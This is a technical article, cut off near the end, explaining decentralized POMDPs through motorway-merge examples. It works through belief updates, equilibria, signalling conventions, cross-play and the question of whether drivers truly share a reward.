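# Dec-POMDPs: planning for agents that share one reward, and why mixed-incentive traffic breaks the assumption

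## Background: several decision makers who see different things

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of several agents who act at the same time, receive different information about their surroundings, and all collect the same reward. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a network router or a driver. The model makes precise the question of how a team should act when its members cannot pool what they know before every decision. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) lists sensor networks, packet routing, traffic lights and teams of robots among its applications.

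Two drivers at a motorway merge fit most of that description. One is coming down the ramp, and a noise barrier hides most of the lane he has to join. The other is already in that lane and can see only the last few metres of the ramp. They have a couple of seconds to act, they cannot talk, and what each should do depends on what the other does. It is much less clear whether they receive the same reward, and this doubt applies to every use of the model in traffic.

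### One driver with a full view

If we treat the other car as part of the environment, we can describe the ramp driver's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state $s$ is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, which here is just whether there is a gap beside him. The action $a$ is what he does, go or yield. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ after he takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

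The reward $R(s,a)$ is the score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose that going when there is a gap earns him 3, while going when there is no gap earns −10 because of the hard braking and the risk of a collision. Yielding when there is no gap earns 2, because the other car passes and he slips in behind it. Yielding when there is a gap earns 0. These illustrative numbers stay fixed from here on.

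The horizon $h$ is the number of steps over which reward counts, and the return is the total over those steps, $\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t,a_t)$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Because the future depends only on the present state, he can find it by working backwards from the last step:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_h(s) = 0.$$

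Here $V_t(s)$ is the most reward he can expect to collect from step $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$. This backward calculation is called dynamic programming, and it doesn't require a record of how he reached $s$.

### One driver with a blocked view

With the barrier back in place, the driver no longer sees the state, and his problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). After action $a$ leads to state $s'$, he receives an observation $o$, such as a glimpse in the mirror or a sensor reading, with probability $O(o \mid a,s')$. He can base his decisions only on his past actions and his observation history, the sequence of observations he has received so far.

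Histories pile up quickly. With two possible readings per step there are already 1,024 different observation histories after ten steps. What rescues the single agent is that he can replace the whole history with a belief $b$, a probability for each state, and update it with Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a,s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

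The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the update for a sensor that is right 85% of the time and an object that is equally likely to be in either of two rooms. The same arithmetic applies to a gap that is equally likely to be there or not, if the gap does not change between readings. One reading of "gap" raises the probability that the gap is there from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97.

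The driver can choose his action from that one number. If he has a single decision to make and believes there is a gap with probability $b$, going has an expected reward of $3b - 10(1-b)$ and yielding has $2(1-b)$, so he should go only when $b$ exceeds 0.8. Before any reading he should yield, for an expected reward of 1. If he can take one reading first, he goes on "gap" (expected reward 1.05) and yields on "no gap" (1.7), which averages 1.375. The reading therefore adds 0.375, and a POMDP policy will take it whenever the delay reduces the reward by less than that.

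Garrido-Merchán credits Åström (1965) with showing that a policy based on the belief can do as well as one based on the full history. Replacing histories with beliefs turns the POMDP back into an MDP whose states are probability distributions. This MDP is harder because there are infinitely many beliefs, but working backwards is still valid.

### Two drivers who both decide

When the other driver also makes decisions, everything that depended on one driver's action depends on both drivers' actions. The transition function takes a joint action $a = (a_1, a_2)$, with one component per driver. There is also a joint observation $o = (o_1, o_2)$, but driver $i$ receives only $o_i$ and is not told directly what the other driver has just done.

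A local policy $\pi_i$ maps each observation history of agent $i$ to that agent's next action. An agent that never randomises does not need to store its past actions, because it can work them out from its policy and its observations. A joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is one local policy for each agent. A planner may compute both local policies together in advance, but on the road each driver has to act on their own history alone.

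A Dec-POMDP can represent communication with ordinary actions and observations, so it needs no separate mechanism for it. Oliehoek and Amato give the example of one agent who can mark a blackboard and another who can see the mark. Similarly, switching on an indicator light is an action for the ramp driver, and seeing it blink is a possible observation for the driver in the lane.

Each driver cannot simply maintain a belief over states as a single agent would, because the update formula now requires the joint action and the joint observation. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) explains that the model contains enough information to define a joint belief, but individual agents cannot compute it while they act because they do not know what their partners did and saw.

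Even if a driver could overcome this and hold the right probabilities for the state, given everything he himself has seen, that would not be enough, as an example in Garrido-Merchán's monograph shows. Two rescuers face two doors, and a victim is equally likely to be behind either one. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the victim's door 80% of the time, then chooses a door without consulting the other. The pair scores 10 if both pick the victim's door, −10 if both pick the empty one, and −20 if they pick different doors.

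A rescuer whose signal points left believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is on the left, regardless of how her partner chooses a door. If her partner follows his own signal, she should go left, for an expected score of −0.4 against −13.6 for going right. If her partner always takes the right-hand door, she should go right, for an expected score of −6, because going left would split them up and score −20. Her best action therefore depends on how her partner chooses as well as on her belief about where the victim is.

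The example also shows that accurate information can be of little use to a team that cannot share it. With these scores, the two rescuers do best by ignoring their signals and always entering the same door, for an average of 0. If the penalty for splitting up were only 2 and the signals were just as accurate, both rescuers should follow their signals, for an average of 5.36. A single planner who saw both signals would average 6 in either case.

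An agent with partners needs probabilities for the state and for what its partners have seen and will do. The probabilities concerning its partners depend on their policies, a complication that doesn't arise for a single agent. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) lists this dependence among the main obstacles to extending POMDP methods to many agents, along with the growing amount of private information each agent must reason about. At the merge, if the main-road driver eases off whenever she notices a car on the ramp, the ramp driver can treat a widening gap as evidence that she has seen him. He can't draw that inference if she eases off at random, and he can't tell from the gap alone which policy she follows.

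The problem can get worse, because her next action depends on what she thinks he has seen, which depends on what she thinks he thinks, and so on. Oliehoek and Amato describe one response, the interactive POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, which models the scene from one agent's point of view and stops the regress at a chosen depth. The problem is also easier if the partner's policy is fixed and known, because each agent can then solve its own belief problem, as *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) notes. But in a team problem, the partner's policy also has to be chosen. Oliehoek and Amato write that, in general, no known summary can replace an agent's individual history without some loss, which is why local policies take whole histories as input and exact solutions take so much computation.

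### What the drivers want

So far only the ramp driver has had a reward. Game theory sorts situations with several agents by how their rewards relate. In a common-payoff situation, every agent receives the same reward. In a zero-sum situation, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum situation, the rewards can relate in any way. Mixed-motive situations are the general-sum cases where the rewards are neither identical nor directly opposed.

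The merge looks mixed-motive because both drivers want to avoid a collision, but each would like to go first. The table shows the payoffs for a single simultaneous decision, with the main-road driver's listed first and the ramp driver's second. The ramp driver's payoffs are the same as before, but "gap" and "no gap" are now the main-road driver's choice to yield or to go.

| | Ramp driver goes | Ramp driver yields |
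|---|---|---|
| **Main-road driver goes** | −10, −10 | 4, 2 |
| **Main-road driver yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own local policy alone. If $J_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everybody else's policies, then $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium when

$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i.$$

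If she goes and he yields, her payoff would drop from 4 to 0 if she yielded instead, and his would drop from 2 to −10 if he went instead, so neither wants to switch. Neither wants to switch when she yields and he goes, either.

In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. She goes with probability 1/5 and he goes with probability 4/15, which leaves each indifferent between going and yielding. (He is indifferent because she yields with probability 0.8, the same threshold as before.) Both go at once in about 5% of encounters. She averages about 0.27 and he averages 0.4, which is worse for each of them than either of the other two equilibria. The definition doesn't rule this equilibrium out, and it gives no basis for choosing between the two sensible outcomes. She prefers the one where she goes first, and he prefers the other.

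If each driver instead receives the sum of the two payoffs, the four cells become −20 when both go, 6 when she goes and he yields, 4 when she yields and he goes, and 0 when both yield. The drivers now agree on the best joint policy, which is worth 6. But the outcome worth 4 is still an equilibrium, since a change by her alone leads to −20 and a change by him alone leads to 0, so they can get stuck there even though their interests don't conflict. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, use the control theorists' name for such a point, a person-by-person optimum. Under a shared reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change that helped one agent would help them all. Garrido-Merchán proves that a Nash equilibrium need not be the best joint policy, and that its value can fall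 short of the best by an arbitrarily large amount.

In a Dec-POMDP all agents share one reward function. Its general-sum relative, the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), has the same states, actions and observations but a separate reward function for each agent. Oliehoek and Amato point out that with separate rewards, "optimal joint policy" no longer has a meaning and equilibrium has to take its place. In the merge example, we got the second set of payoffs by adding the drivers' payoffs from the first, but nothing guarantees that real drivers combine their payoffs this way.

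### Where the model came from

The idea of a group whose members share a goal but have different information predates its use in computer science. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted to develop a theory of organizations and began with a deliberately simple kind, the team. Radner and Marschak (1955) continued the work in *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper that was published in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962. In these early models, each member made a single decision.

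Control theorists took up the version of the problem that unfolds over time. In 1971 Hans Witsenhausen described what are still called non-classical information structures, in which no single decision maker remembers everything that anyone has known. Sinha and colleagues say this is why ordinary dynamic programming does not apply to Dec-POMDPs.

The name Dec-POMDP dates from a conference paper by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. They extended the POMDP to several agents with local observations and found the resulting problem far harder than the single-agent one. They noted that control theory had equivalent models, and that Peshkin and colleagues were using essentially the same model that year, under the name "partially observable identical payoff stochastic game". Bernstein, Givan and colleagues published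 the journal version under the same title in 2002. Pynadath and Tambe introduced another near-equivalent that year, the multiagent team decision problem, but Dec-POMDP became the usual name.

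## How to write a traffic scene as a Dec-POMDP

To write down a Dec-POMDP, a modeller has to fill in nine components:

$$\langle I,\; S,\; \{A_i\},\; T,\; R,\; \{\Omega_i\},\; O,\; b_0,\; h \rangle .$$

The set of agents is $I$, and the set of states is $S$. Agent $i$ has a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of possible observations $\Omega_i$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the reward $R(s,a)$ and the observation function $O(o \mid a,s')$ work as they did for one driver, except that $a$ and $o$ are joint. The start distribution $b_0$ gives the probability of each initial state, and $h$ is the horizon.

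Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*, set out the order of events. The scene begins in state $s_0$ with probability $b_0(s_0)$. At each step every agent chooses an action from its own observation history, the team collects $R(s_t,a_t)$, the state changes, and each agent receives its own part of the joint observation. The value of a joint policy is the total reward it can expect to collect:

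$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; b_0,\pi\right].$$

A planner can compute this by working backwards, as before, but now has to carry the histories along:

$$V^{\pi}_t(s,\bar o) = R(s,\pi(\bar o)) + \sum_{s'} \sum_{o} T(s' \mid s,\pi(\bar o))\, O(o \mid \pi(\bar o),s')\, V^{\pi}_{t+1}(s',\bar o o), \qquad V^{\pi}_h = 0.$$

Here $\bar o$ is the joint observation history, $\pi(\bar o)$ is the joint action the agents take when each responds to its own part of that history, and $\bar o o$ is the same history with one more observation added at the end. Averaging $V^{\pi}_0$ over the start distribution gives $V(\pi)$. The formula has no maximum because it evaluates a given joint policy and doesn't search for the best one.

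The agents do not see the reward while acting. A planner uses it to compare joint policies in advance. If a driver would learn something from the outcome, for example by hearing another driver honk, the honk belongs among the observations.

The modeller chooses each of the nine components, and these choices vary across traffic papers. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) models a motorway on-ramp. *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) and *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) model crossings without traffic lights. All three mix automated cars with human drivers.

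### Which road users are agents

An agent is a road user whose policy the planner chooses. The behavior of every other road user is part of the transition function. In all three models, the agents are automated cars and the human drivers are part of the environment.

That means somebody has to write down how the humans drive. Guo and colleagues use the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver follows the car ahead. It gives the acceleration as

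$$\dot v = \alpha\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_d}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{g^*}{g}\right)^2\right], \qquad g^* = g_0 + \max\!\left(0,\; v\tau + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{\alpha\beta}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the driver's maximum acceleration, $\beta$ a comfortable rate of braking, $v$ the current speed, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the driver is closing on the car ahead, $g$ the gap to that car and $g^*$ the gap the driver would like. Guo and colleagues set the desired speed $v_d$ to 15 m/s, the time gap $\tau$ to 1 second and the minimum gap $g_0$ to 5 metres. A driver doing 10 m/s behind a car at the same speed would then like a gap of 15 metres. With 30 metres available, he accelerates at about 55% of his maximum. With exactly 15, he brakes gently.

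A formula like this fixes how the human driver reacts to a given state. It can't represent a driver who lets one car in and then refuses the next, unless the state also includes something like his remaining patience. Fan and colleagues partly address this by simulating hesitant, nominal and aggressive human drivers. Style affects what a driver does next, so strictly speaking it belongs in the state, even though no other car can observe it. The record Fan and colleagues keep for each vehicle contains position, speed, acceleration, distance to the stop line, waiting time, lane, intended turn and type, but not driver style.

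The choice of agents also determines the type of problem. The scene is an ordinary POMDP if the planner programs one automated car and everyone else follows fixed rules, and it becomes a Dec-POMDP when the planner programs a second car.

The fixed set $I$ is also an awkward fit for traffic, because cars come and go. Fan and colleagues put every automated car of an episode into $I$, but only the front car in each lane makes crossing decisions, and only within 55 metres of the stop line. The cars behind it follow. Guo and colleagues always control eight cars, and when one leaves the crossing, control passes to the car behind it. An agent in their model is therefore closer to a slot than to a car, and its observation history can jump from one vehicle to another unless the designer resets it. To avoid mixing up data from different cars in training, Fan and colleagues store each car's data under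 a permanent identity.

### What is in the state and what each car sees

The state has to contain whatever affects the next state or the reward. For Teng and colleagues, this is the position and velocity of every vehicle, including human-driven ones. Fan and colleagues also need each car's accumulated waiting time, because their reward for getting through the crossing shrinks the longer a car has waited. Their cars learn about each other by radio, and messages can arrive late or never. A message in transit can change what a car knows later, so a complete state would also include these messages and each car's last record of every other car.

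The modeller chooses which information each car's observations leave out. In the merge model of Teng and colleagues, a car observes its own state and the relative positions and speeds of up to four of its nearest neighbours within 150 metres. In the model of Fan and colleagues, a car uses the latest valid record it has received about each vehicle, so two cars can have different information about where a third one is.

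Guo and colleagues hide much more from each car, which observes only its own position and speed. They say they withheld information about the surrounding human drivers to make the problem partially observable. No real sensor has this limitation. Their model also reveals some of the hidden information indirectly, because a car that gets too close to another may choose only among braking actions. A car can therefore infer from its permitted actions that something is near, and in a strict Dec-POMDP that information should be part of $\Omega_i$.

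Other drivers' destinations and next moves are usually hidden, along with whatever a barrier or a lorry blocks from view. At the crossing of Fan and colleagues, a vehicle's record includes whether it will turn left or go straight, but an automated car has to guess from a human driver's recent motion whether that driver will stop or go. On a ramp, everyone knows where the car is headed, but the others don't know how urgently it needs a gap.

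How much of the past a car may use also matters. The policies of Teng and colleagues choose an action from the current observation alone. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls such policies reactive and warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, although they do well where the history adds little. The ramp observation already includes speeds, which helps. But when a fifth car pushes a neighbour out of the nearest four, a reactive policy keeps no record of that neighbour, while a human driver would remember it for a few seconds.

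If the start distribution covers only the state, the order of events given above has agents act before they receive their first observation, whereas a driver on a ramp can look before acting. Amato notes that some papers add an initial observation. Sinha and colleagues do so by defining the start distribution over the state and observations together. An opening step in which no agent's action has any effect also lets agents observe before their actions matter.

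### Actions, signals and the length of a step

In the ramp model, a car can change lane to the left or right, accelerate, decelerate or hold its speed. It has no indicator, so it can signal its intentions only through its motion. Neighbouring cars can see that motion, so a joint policy could in principle use a slight deceleration as a message.

Fan and colleagues give each car two actions, Stop and Go, and a radio. Each car makes a provisional choice and broadcasts it. An onboard rule then compares that choice with the messages received and with nearby human traffic, and may change Go to Stop. Because a car always broadcasts its provisional choice, the designer has fixed the meaning of every message in advance. The alternative is to model a signal as an action the car chooses freely, whose meaning depends entirely on the joint policy, as in the merging example below.

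Fan and colleagues use time steps of a tenth of a second. At 50 km/h a car covers the last 55 metres in about four seconds, so it makes roughly 40 decisions. Short steps let a car react quickly but make observation histories longer.

Many models also multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Amato says that people typically use either a finite horizon or a discount, but Teng and colleagues and Fan and colleagues use both. The effect of $\gamma$ depends on the step length. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an outcome ten seconds away keeps 90% of its weight if a step lasts one second, but only 37% if it lasts a tenth of a second. Shortening the steps without raising $\gamma$ therefore makes the drivers much more short-sighted.

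### How several outcomes become one number

The reward is the hardest component to justify because $R$ produces a single number, while the people in a traffic scene differ in how long their trips take and how safe and comfortable they feel.

Teng and colleagues score each automated car for speed, distance from the car ahead, avoiding collisions and not merging too late, then add up the scores across cars. Guo and colleagues also add up scores across cars, rewarding speed and penalizing crawling and collisions. Fan and colleagues average the scores of the cars that are currently making decisions, then add a term for the whole crossing that rises as vehicles clear it and falls as queues form.

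With a fixed number of cars, adding and averaging their scores rank joint policies in the same order. When the number changes from step to step, the rankings can differ. Suppose a collision lowers the score of the car involved by 10 points. A sum always lowers the team's score by 10, but an average lowers it by 10 when that car is alone and by 1 when ten cars are deciding, so the team has less reason to avoid collisions when the crossing is busy. With a sum, a car that earns a positive score at every step also adds more to the team's total the longer it stays. Guo and colleagues mention this effect. In their experience, positive rewards encourage agents to take more steps and negative ones encourage them to finish.

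The reward could instead count only throughput, the number of vehicles that get through. This is easy to measure and treats every vehicle alike, but it gives no weight to how hard anyone had to brake.

It also matters whose outcomes the shared reward includes. At the ramp, the sum covers automated cars only. If one of them makes a human driver brake, the shared reward doesn't fall unless the manoeuvre also leaves an automated car with too short a gap or in a collision. Teng and colleagues add a safeguard for the automated cars. Each one has a safety cost, based on collisions and on how soon it would hit its neighbours at current speeds, and the expected total must stay below a limit for that car. Under a plain sum, time saved by several cars could outweigh extra danger to one, but the separate limits cap the danger to each car. They call the result a constrained Dec-POMDP.

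A traffic model labelled a Dec-POMDP does not always have a shared reward. Guo and colleagues state explicitly that the Dec-POMDP setting does not allow individual rewards. *Z-Merge* (2025) also describes its on-ramp problem as a Dec-POMDP, but each agent maximises the expected total of its own reward, $\mathcal{R}_i$. Part of that reward measures the efficiency of traffic as a whole, so the agents' interests overlap, but unless their reward functions are identical, the model is a POSG. The quick check is to look for an agent index on the reward, preferably in the learning rule as well as the stated objective. Fan and colleagues state a single objective for the team, yet in training each car learns from its own score plus the common traffic term.

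### The merging example

In the background section's payoff table, both drivers moved at once and neither had private information. To show what a Dec-POMDP adds, we need a merge where one driver knows something the other doesn't and has a way to communicate it. The version below has both features and its own payoffs. From here on, "merging example" refers to this version.

A car on the ramp either needs a gap now, because its lane is about to end, or could just as well wait, each with probability 0.5. The merging car knows which is true and either signals or stays silent. The car in the main lane correctly observes whether there is a signal with probability 0.9 in both cases, then opens a gap or keeps its speed.

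If the lane car opens a gap, it gets −2, and the merging car gets 5 if it needs the gap and 1 if it doesn't. If the lane car keeps its speed, both get 0. The shared reward is the sum, so opening a gap yields 3 when the merging car needs it and −1 when it doesn't.

| Component | In the merging example |
|---|---|
| Agents | The merging car and the lane car |
| States | In need or not in need, together with the step (0 or 1) |
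| Actions | Merging car at step 0: signal or stay silent. Lane car at step 1: open a gap or keep speed |
| Transitions | The need stays as it is; the step goes from 0 to 1 |
| Reward | 0 at step 0. At step 1: 3 for a gap in need, −1 for a gap not in need, 0 for no gap |
| Observations | Merging car: its own need, from the start. Lane car: nothing at step 0, then "signal" or "no signal" |
| Observation probabilities | The lane car's reading matches what the merging car did with probability 0.9 |
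| Start distribution | In need with probability 0.5 |
| Horizon | 2 steps |

Strictly, each car has an action at both steps, but we can ignore the lane car's first action and the merging car's second because they have no effect. Each car then has one choice in each of two situations, which gives it four local policies. Together the cars have 16 joint policies, few enough to evaluate them all, but this quickly becomes impossible as scenes grow.

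Take the joint policy in which the merging car signals only if it is in need, and the lane car opens only if it reads a signal. When there is a need, the lane car reads the signal correctly and opens 90% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. When there is no need, it sees a signal that isn't there 10% of the time and opens for nothing, for an expected reward of 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. The two cases are equally likely, so the value is 1.30. In general,

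$$V(\pi) = 1.5\,\Pr(\text{open} \mid \text{need}) - 0.5\,\Pr(\text{open} \mid \text{no need}),$$

and this gives all 16 values:

| Merging car's policy | Lane car opens if it reads a signal | Lane car opens if it reads no signal | Lane car always opens | Lane car never opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signals only if in need** | 1.30 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **Signals only if not in need** | −0.30 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
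| **Always signals** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **Never signals** | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |

The best value is 1.30, and two joint policies reach it. Randomising would not help, since a Dec-POMDP always has a deterministic optimal joint policy, as Amato notes. Under both policies, the lane car bears the loss for every gap. The summed reward does not show this, but it matters once the lane car's driver cares about her own payoff.

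### What the signal is worth, and what misreading costs

If the lane car ignores the signal, its best policy is to always open, which gives an average reward of 1.00. Using the signal adds 0.30. The lane car saves 1 point in the 45% of encounters where there is no need and it correctly keeps its speed, which adds 0.45 on average. It loses 3 points in the 5% of encounters where there is a need but it misses the signal and fails to open, which subtracts 0.15 on average.

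A planner that saw everything and controlled both cars would open a gap exactly when the merging car needed one, for a reward of 1.50. The two cars earn 0.20 less than that. Missed signals account for 0.15 of the difference, as above, and the other 0.05 comes from needless gaps that the lane car opens when it detects a signal that wasn't sent.

If the lane car reads the signal correctly with probability $q$, the value of using the signal is $2q - 0.5$. Perfect reading would eliminate the gap in value, even though the cars would still act separately. Below $q = 0.75$, the lane car should ignore the signal and always open. At $q = 0.9$, if the merging car could signal three times and the lane car followed the majority of three independent readings, the lane car would be right 97.2% of the time. The value would then rise to 1.444, minus any penalty for the delay.

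The loss from decentralisation here comes from noise on one channel, so a better indicator lamp would remove most of it. But with more cars, each holding a private fact that matters to the others, even perfect signals may not be able to carry all the useful information.

### Two good conventions that do not mix

The two joint policies with a value of 1.30 differ only in whether a signal or silence means "I need a gap". Nothing in the nine components favours one over the other, so a planner that computes both local policies together can pick either joint policy.

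Cars from different planners can fail to coordinate even when they share the same reward and each follows its part of an optimal joint policy. If the merging car signals when it needs a gap but the lane car takes silence to mean need, the lane car opens a gap mostly when it shouldn't. The value is then −0.30, which is worse than if the lane car never opened a gap.

Dec-POMDPs typically have many joint policies with the maximum return, and these may be incompatible with one another, according to *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025). Researchers measure the resulting loss in return with a cross-play score. They train several teams separately, swap members between them and record the return. For two teams, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) averages the returns of the two mixed pairings.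 In the merging example, with one team from each convention, the cross-play score is −0.30, compared with 1.30 for each team on its own.

Suppose the lane car meets a stranger who follows one of the two conventions, and let $m$ be the probability that the stranger follows the same convention as the lane car. Relying on the signal has an expected reward of $1.3m - 0.3(1-m)$, while always opening has an expected reward of 1. The lane car should rely on the signal only if $m$ is above about 0.81. At even odds, relying on it has an expected reward of 0.50.

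*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) builds this caution into training. The method looks for symmetries, which are ways to relabel states, actions and observations without changing the Dec-POMDP. In the merging example, swapping "signal" with "silent" and "signal read" with "no signal read" leaves every probability and payoff the same. Other-play scores a joint policy by its average return when each agent's labels may have been swapped independently of its partner's. Either convention then averages 0.50, while always opening still gets 1.00. Other-play would give up the signal in this merge, losing 0.30 of reward but gaining a policy that works with any partner.

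Sometimes there is no such safe fallback. Benintendi and colleagues describe a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards without talking. Teams that train together settle on a habit such as "always green", which fails when one of their players is paired with a player from a team whose habit is "always purple". Other-play removes these habits but leaves the players no way to choose among five cards that are now interchangeable. The researchers let each agent see where its partner's attention was a step earlier, and train the agents to converge on the same object. This gave better cross-play scores than the methods they compared it with, in the card game and two harder ones.

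Drivers mostly avoid this problem because they learned what an indicator means before they met. A Dec-POMDP has no such convention unless the modeller adds one. One way to do this is to treat the lane car as part of the environment, with the fixed rule "open if you read a signal". The merging car then has only one sensible policy. A small penalty for each signal would not break the tie in this example, because both conventions use the signal in half of all encounters. It would favour the ordinary meaning only if cars in need were the minority.

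### When the cars together know the state

Bernstein and colleagues identify a special case in which the agents could always work out the state by pooling their latest observations. Formally, there is a function $J$ such that $J(o_1,o_2) = s'$ whenever the agents can receive $o_1$ and $o_2$ in state $s'$. A Dec-POMDP with this property is called a decentralized Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP. The name is a little misleading, because each agent may still see very little on its own.

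The merging example is a Dec-MDP because the two cars' observations together determine the state, which consists of the need and the step. The merging car observes the need, and the lane car's observation reveals the step because that car gets a reading only at step 1. The noise in that reading doesn't affect the classification because it concerns what the merging car did, which the state doesn't record. If we added the last signal to the state, the merging car would also have to observe its own signal for the example to remain a Dec-MDP.

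The merging car has all the information, but the lane car makes the only decision that earns any reward. Joint observability means that the agents have the information collectively, but the agent that needs it to make a decision may not have it.

The two rescuers from the background section are not in a Dec-MDP, because both of their signals can be wrong. A planner who saw the victim would get 10 every time, while one who saw only the signals would average 6. In a Dec-MDP these two values are equal, and in the merging example both are 1.50.

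In most traffic scenes, the agents' combined observations don't determine the state. At the ramp in Teng and colleagues' paper, a human-driven car may be out of range of every automated car, or crowded out of every list of four neighbours, so no agent observes it even though it is part of the state. At Guo and colleagues' crossing, the observations determine the state by definition, because the state is the automated cars' observations joined end to end. But that state omits the human-driven cars, which affect how the automated ones can move, so what happens next depends on more than the state and the joint action. If the state includes the human-driven cars, as the Markov assumption requires, the observations no longer determine it.

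## How to test whether the drivers share a reward

A modeller can add up any set of payoffs, including the ones in the merging example, where every gap leaves only the lane car worse off. Being able to add up the drivers' payoffs therefore doesn't show that each driver will act as if they received the total.

If all the drivers receive the same reward, the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium (see the background section). No driver has a reason to mislead another, because a partner who acts on false information lowers the reward of both by the same amount. A single planner can work out a joint policy, give each driver its part, and expect every driver to follow it. Each of these properties can fail when the drivers have separate rewards, and a modeller can check for each failure.

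McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, applied the equilibrium property to voting. Jury theorems give conditions under which people who want the same outcome, but hold different information, decide better on average by voting than any one of them would alone. The "naive" versions assume that people vote for whatever their own information favours, which a strategic voter might not do. McLennan pointed out that "sophisticated" versions, which allow for strategic voting, follow automatically, because the best joint policy is an equilibrium and does at least as well as naive voting.

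A planner can also keep a team out of the inferior equilibria described in the background section. In a small game that Sinha and colleagues use, two agents both receive 6 if they choose one matching pair of actions, 2 if they choose the other, and −10 if they mismatch. If the agents start out favouring the worse pair 90% of the time and then take turns improving their policies, they settle on that pair and receive only 2.

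### Who would gain by changing policy alone

The deviation test starts from the best joint policy under the proposed shared reward. For each agent, the modeller holds the other agents' policies fixed and calculates how much that agent could increase its own reward by changing policy. This makes each check a single-agent problem. If no agent can gain, the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of the POSG, and the agents will keep to it without enforcement. The test requires each agent's separate reward, so a modeller who has kept only the sum can't run it.

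In the merging example, one policy has an expected joint reward of 1.30. The merging car signals only if it is in need, and the lane car opens a gap only if it reads a signal. The lane car therefore opens a gap in 90% of the encounters with a need and 10% of those without. The merging car's expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 2.30. The lane car opens a gap in half of all encounters and loses 2 each time, so its expected reward is −1.00. The table lists the separate rewards for this joint policy and three alternatives, with the merging car's first.

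| | Lane car opens if it reads a signal | Lane car never opens |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging car signals only if in need** | 2.30, −1.00 | 0, 0 |
| **Merging car always signals** | 2.70, −1.80 | 0, 0 |

If the lane car stops opening gaps, its reward rises by 1.00. If instead the merging car signals every time, it gets a gap it doesn't need in an extra 40% of all encounters, which adds 0.40 to its reward. Those extra gaps lower the lane car's reward by 0.80, so the total reward falls from 1.30 to 0.90. Both cars therefore have a reason to leave the 1.30 policy.

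The lane car's temptation does more damage. Every gap it opens lowers its own reward by 2 and brings it no benefit, so its best policy is never to open one, whatever the merging car does. With separate rewards, every equilibrium therefore has no gaps, and both cars get 0. The merging car would give up part of its 2.30 to avoid this, but the model gives it no way to transfer reward to the lane car.

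Real drivers may not change policy for a tiny gain. Game theorists allow for this with the $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing alone. The 1.30 policy is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium only if $\epsilon$ is at least 1.00, the full amount the lane car loses by cooperating.

A joint policy can pass the deviation test even when the drivers don't share a reward. In the background section's payoff table, the total is highest when the main-road driver goes and the ramp driver yields, and this is also an equilibrium when each driver has a separate payoff. The ramp driver would rather go first, but he can't make that happen by changing only his own action. In that scene, both drivers would therefore follow a highway code that gives the main road priority, even without enforcement, and a planner who treated them as a team would give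 them policies that both would follow. The merging example differs because its best joint policy requires one driver to accept a lower payoff than he could get by deviating.

### When a driver would rather mislead

With separate rewards, the lane car never opens a gap, so the merging example can't show how much harm misleading signals do on their own. Suppose instead that the lane car's driver maximises the sum of the two rewards, while the merging car still maximises its own. If the merging car signalled honestly, she would follow the signal, for a total of 1.30. But a gap brings the merging car 5 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't, while no gap brings it 0, so it would always signal.

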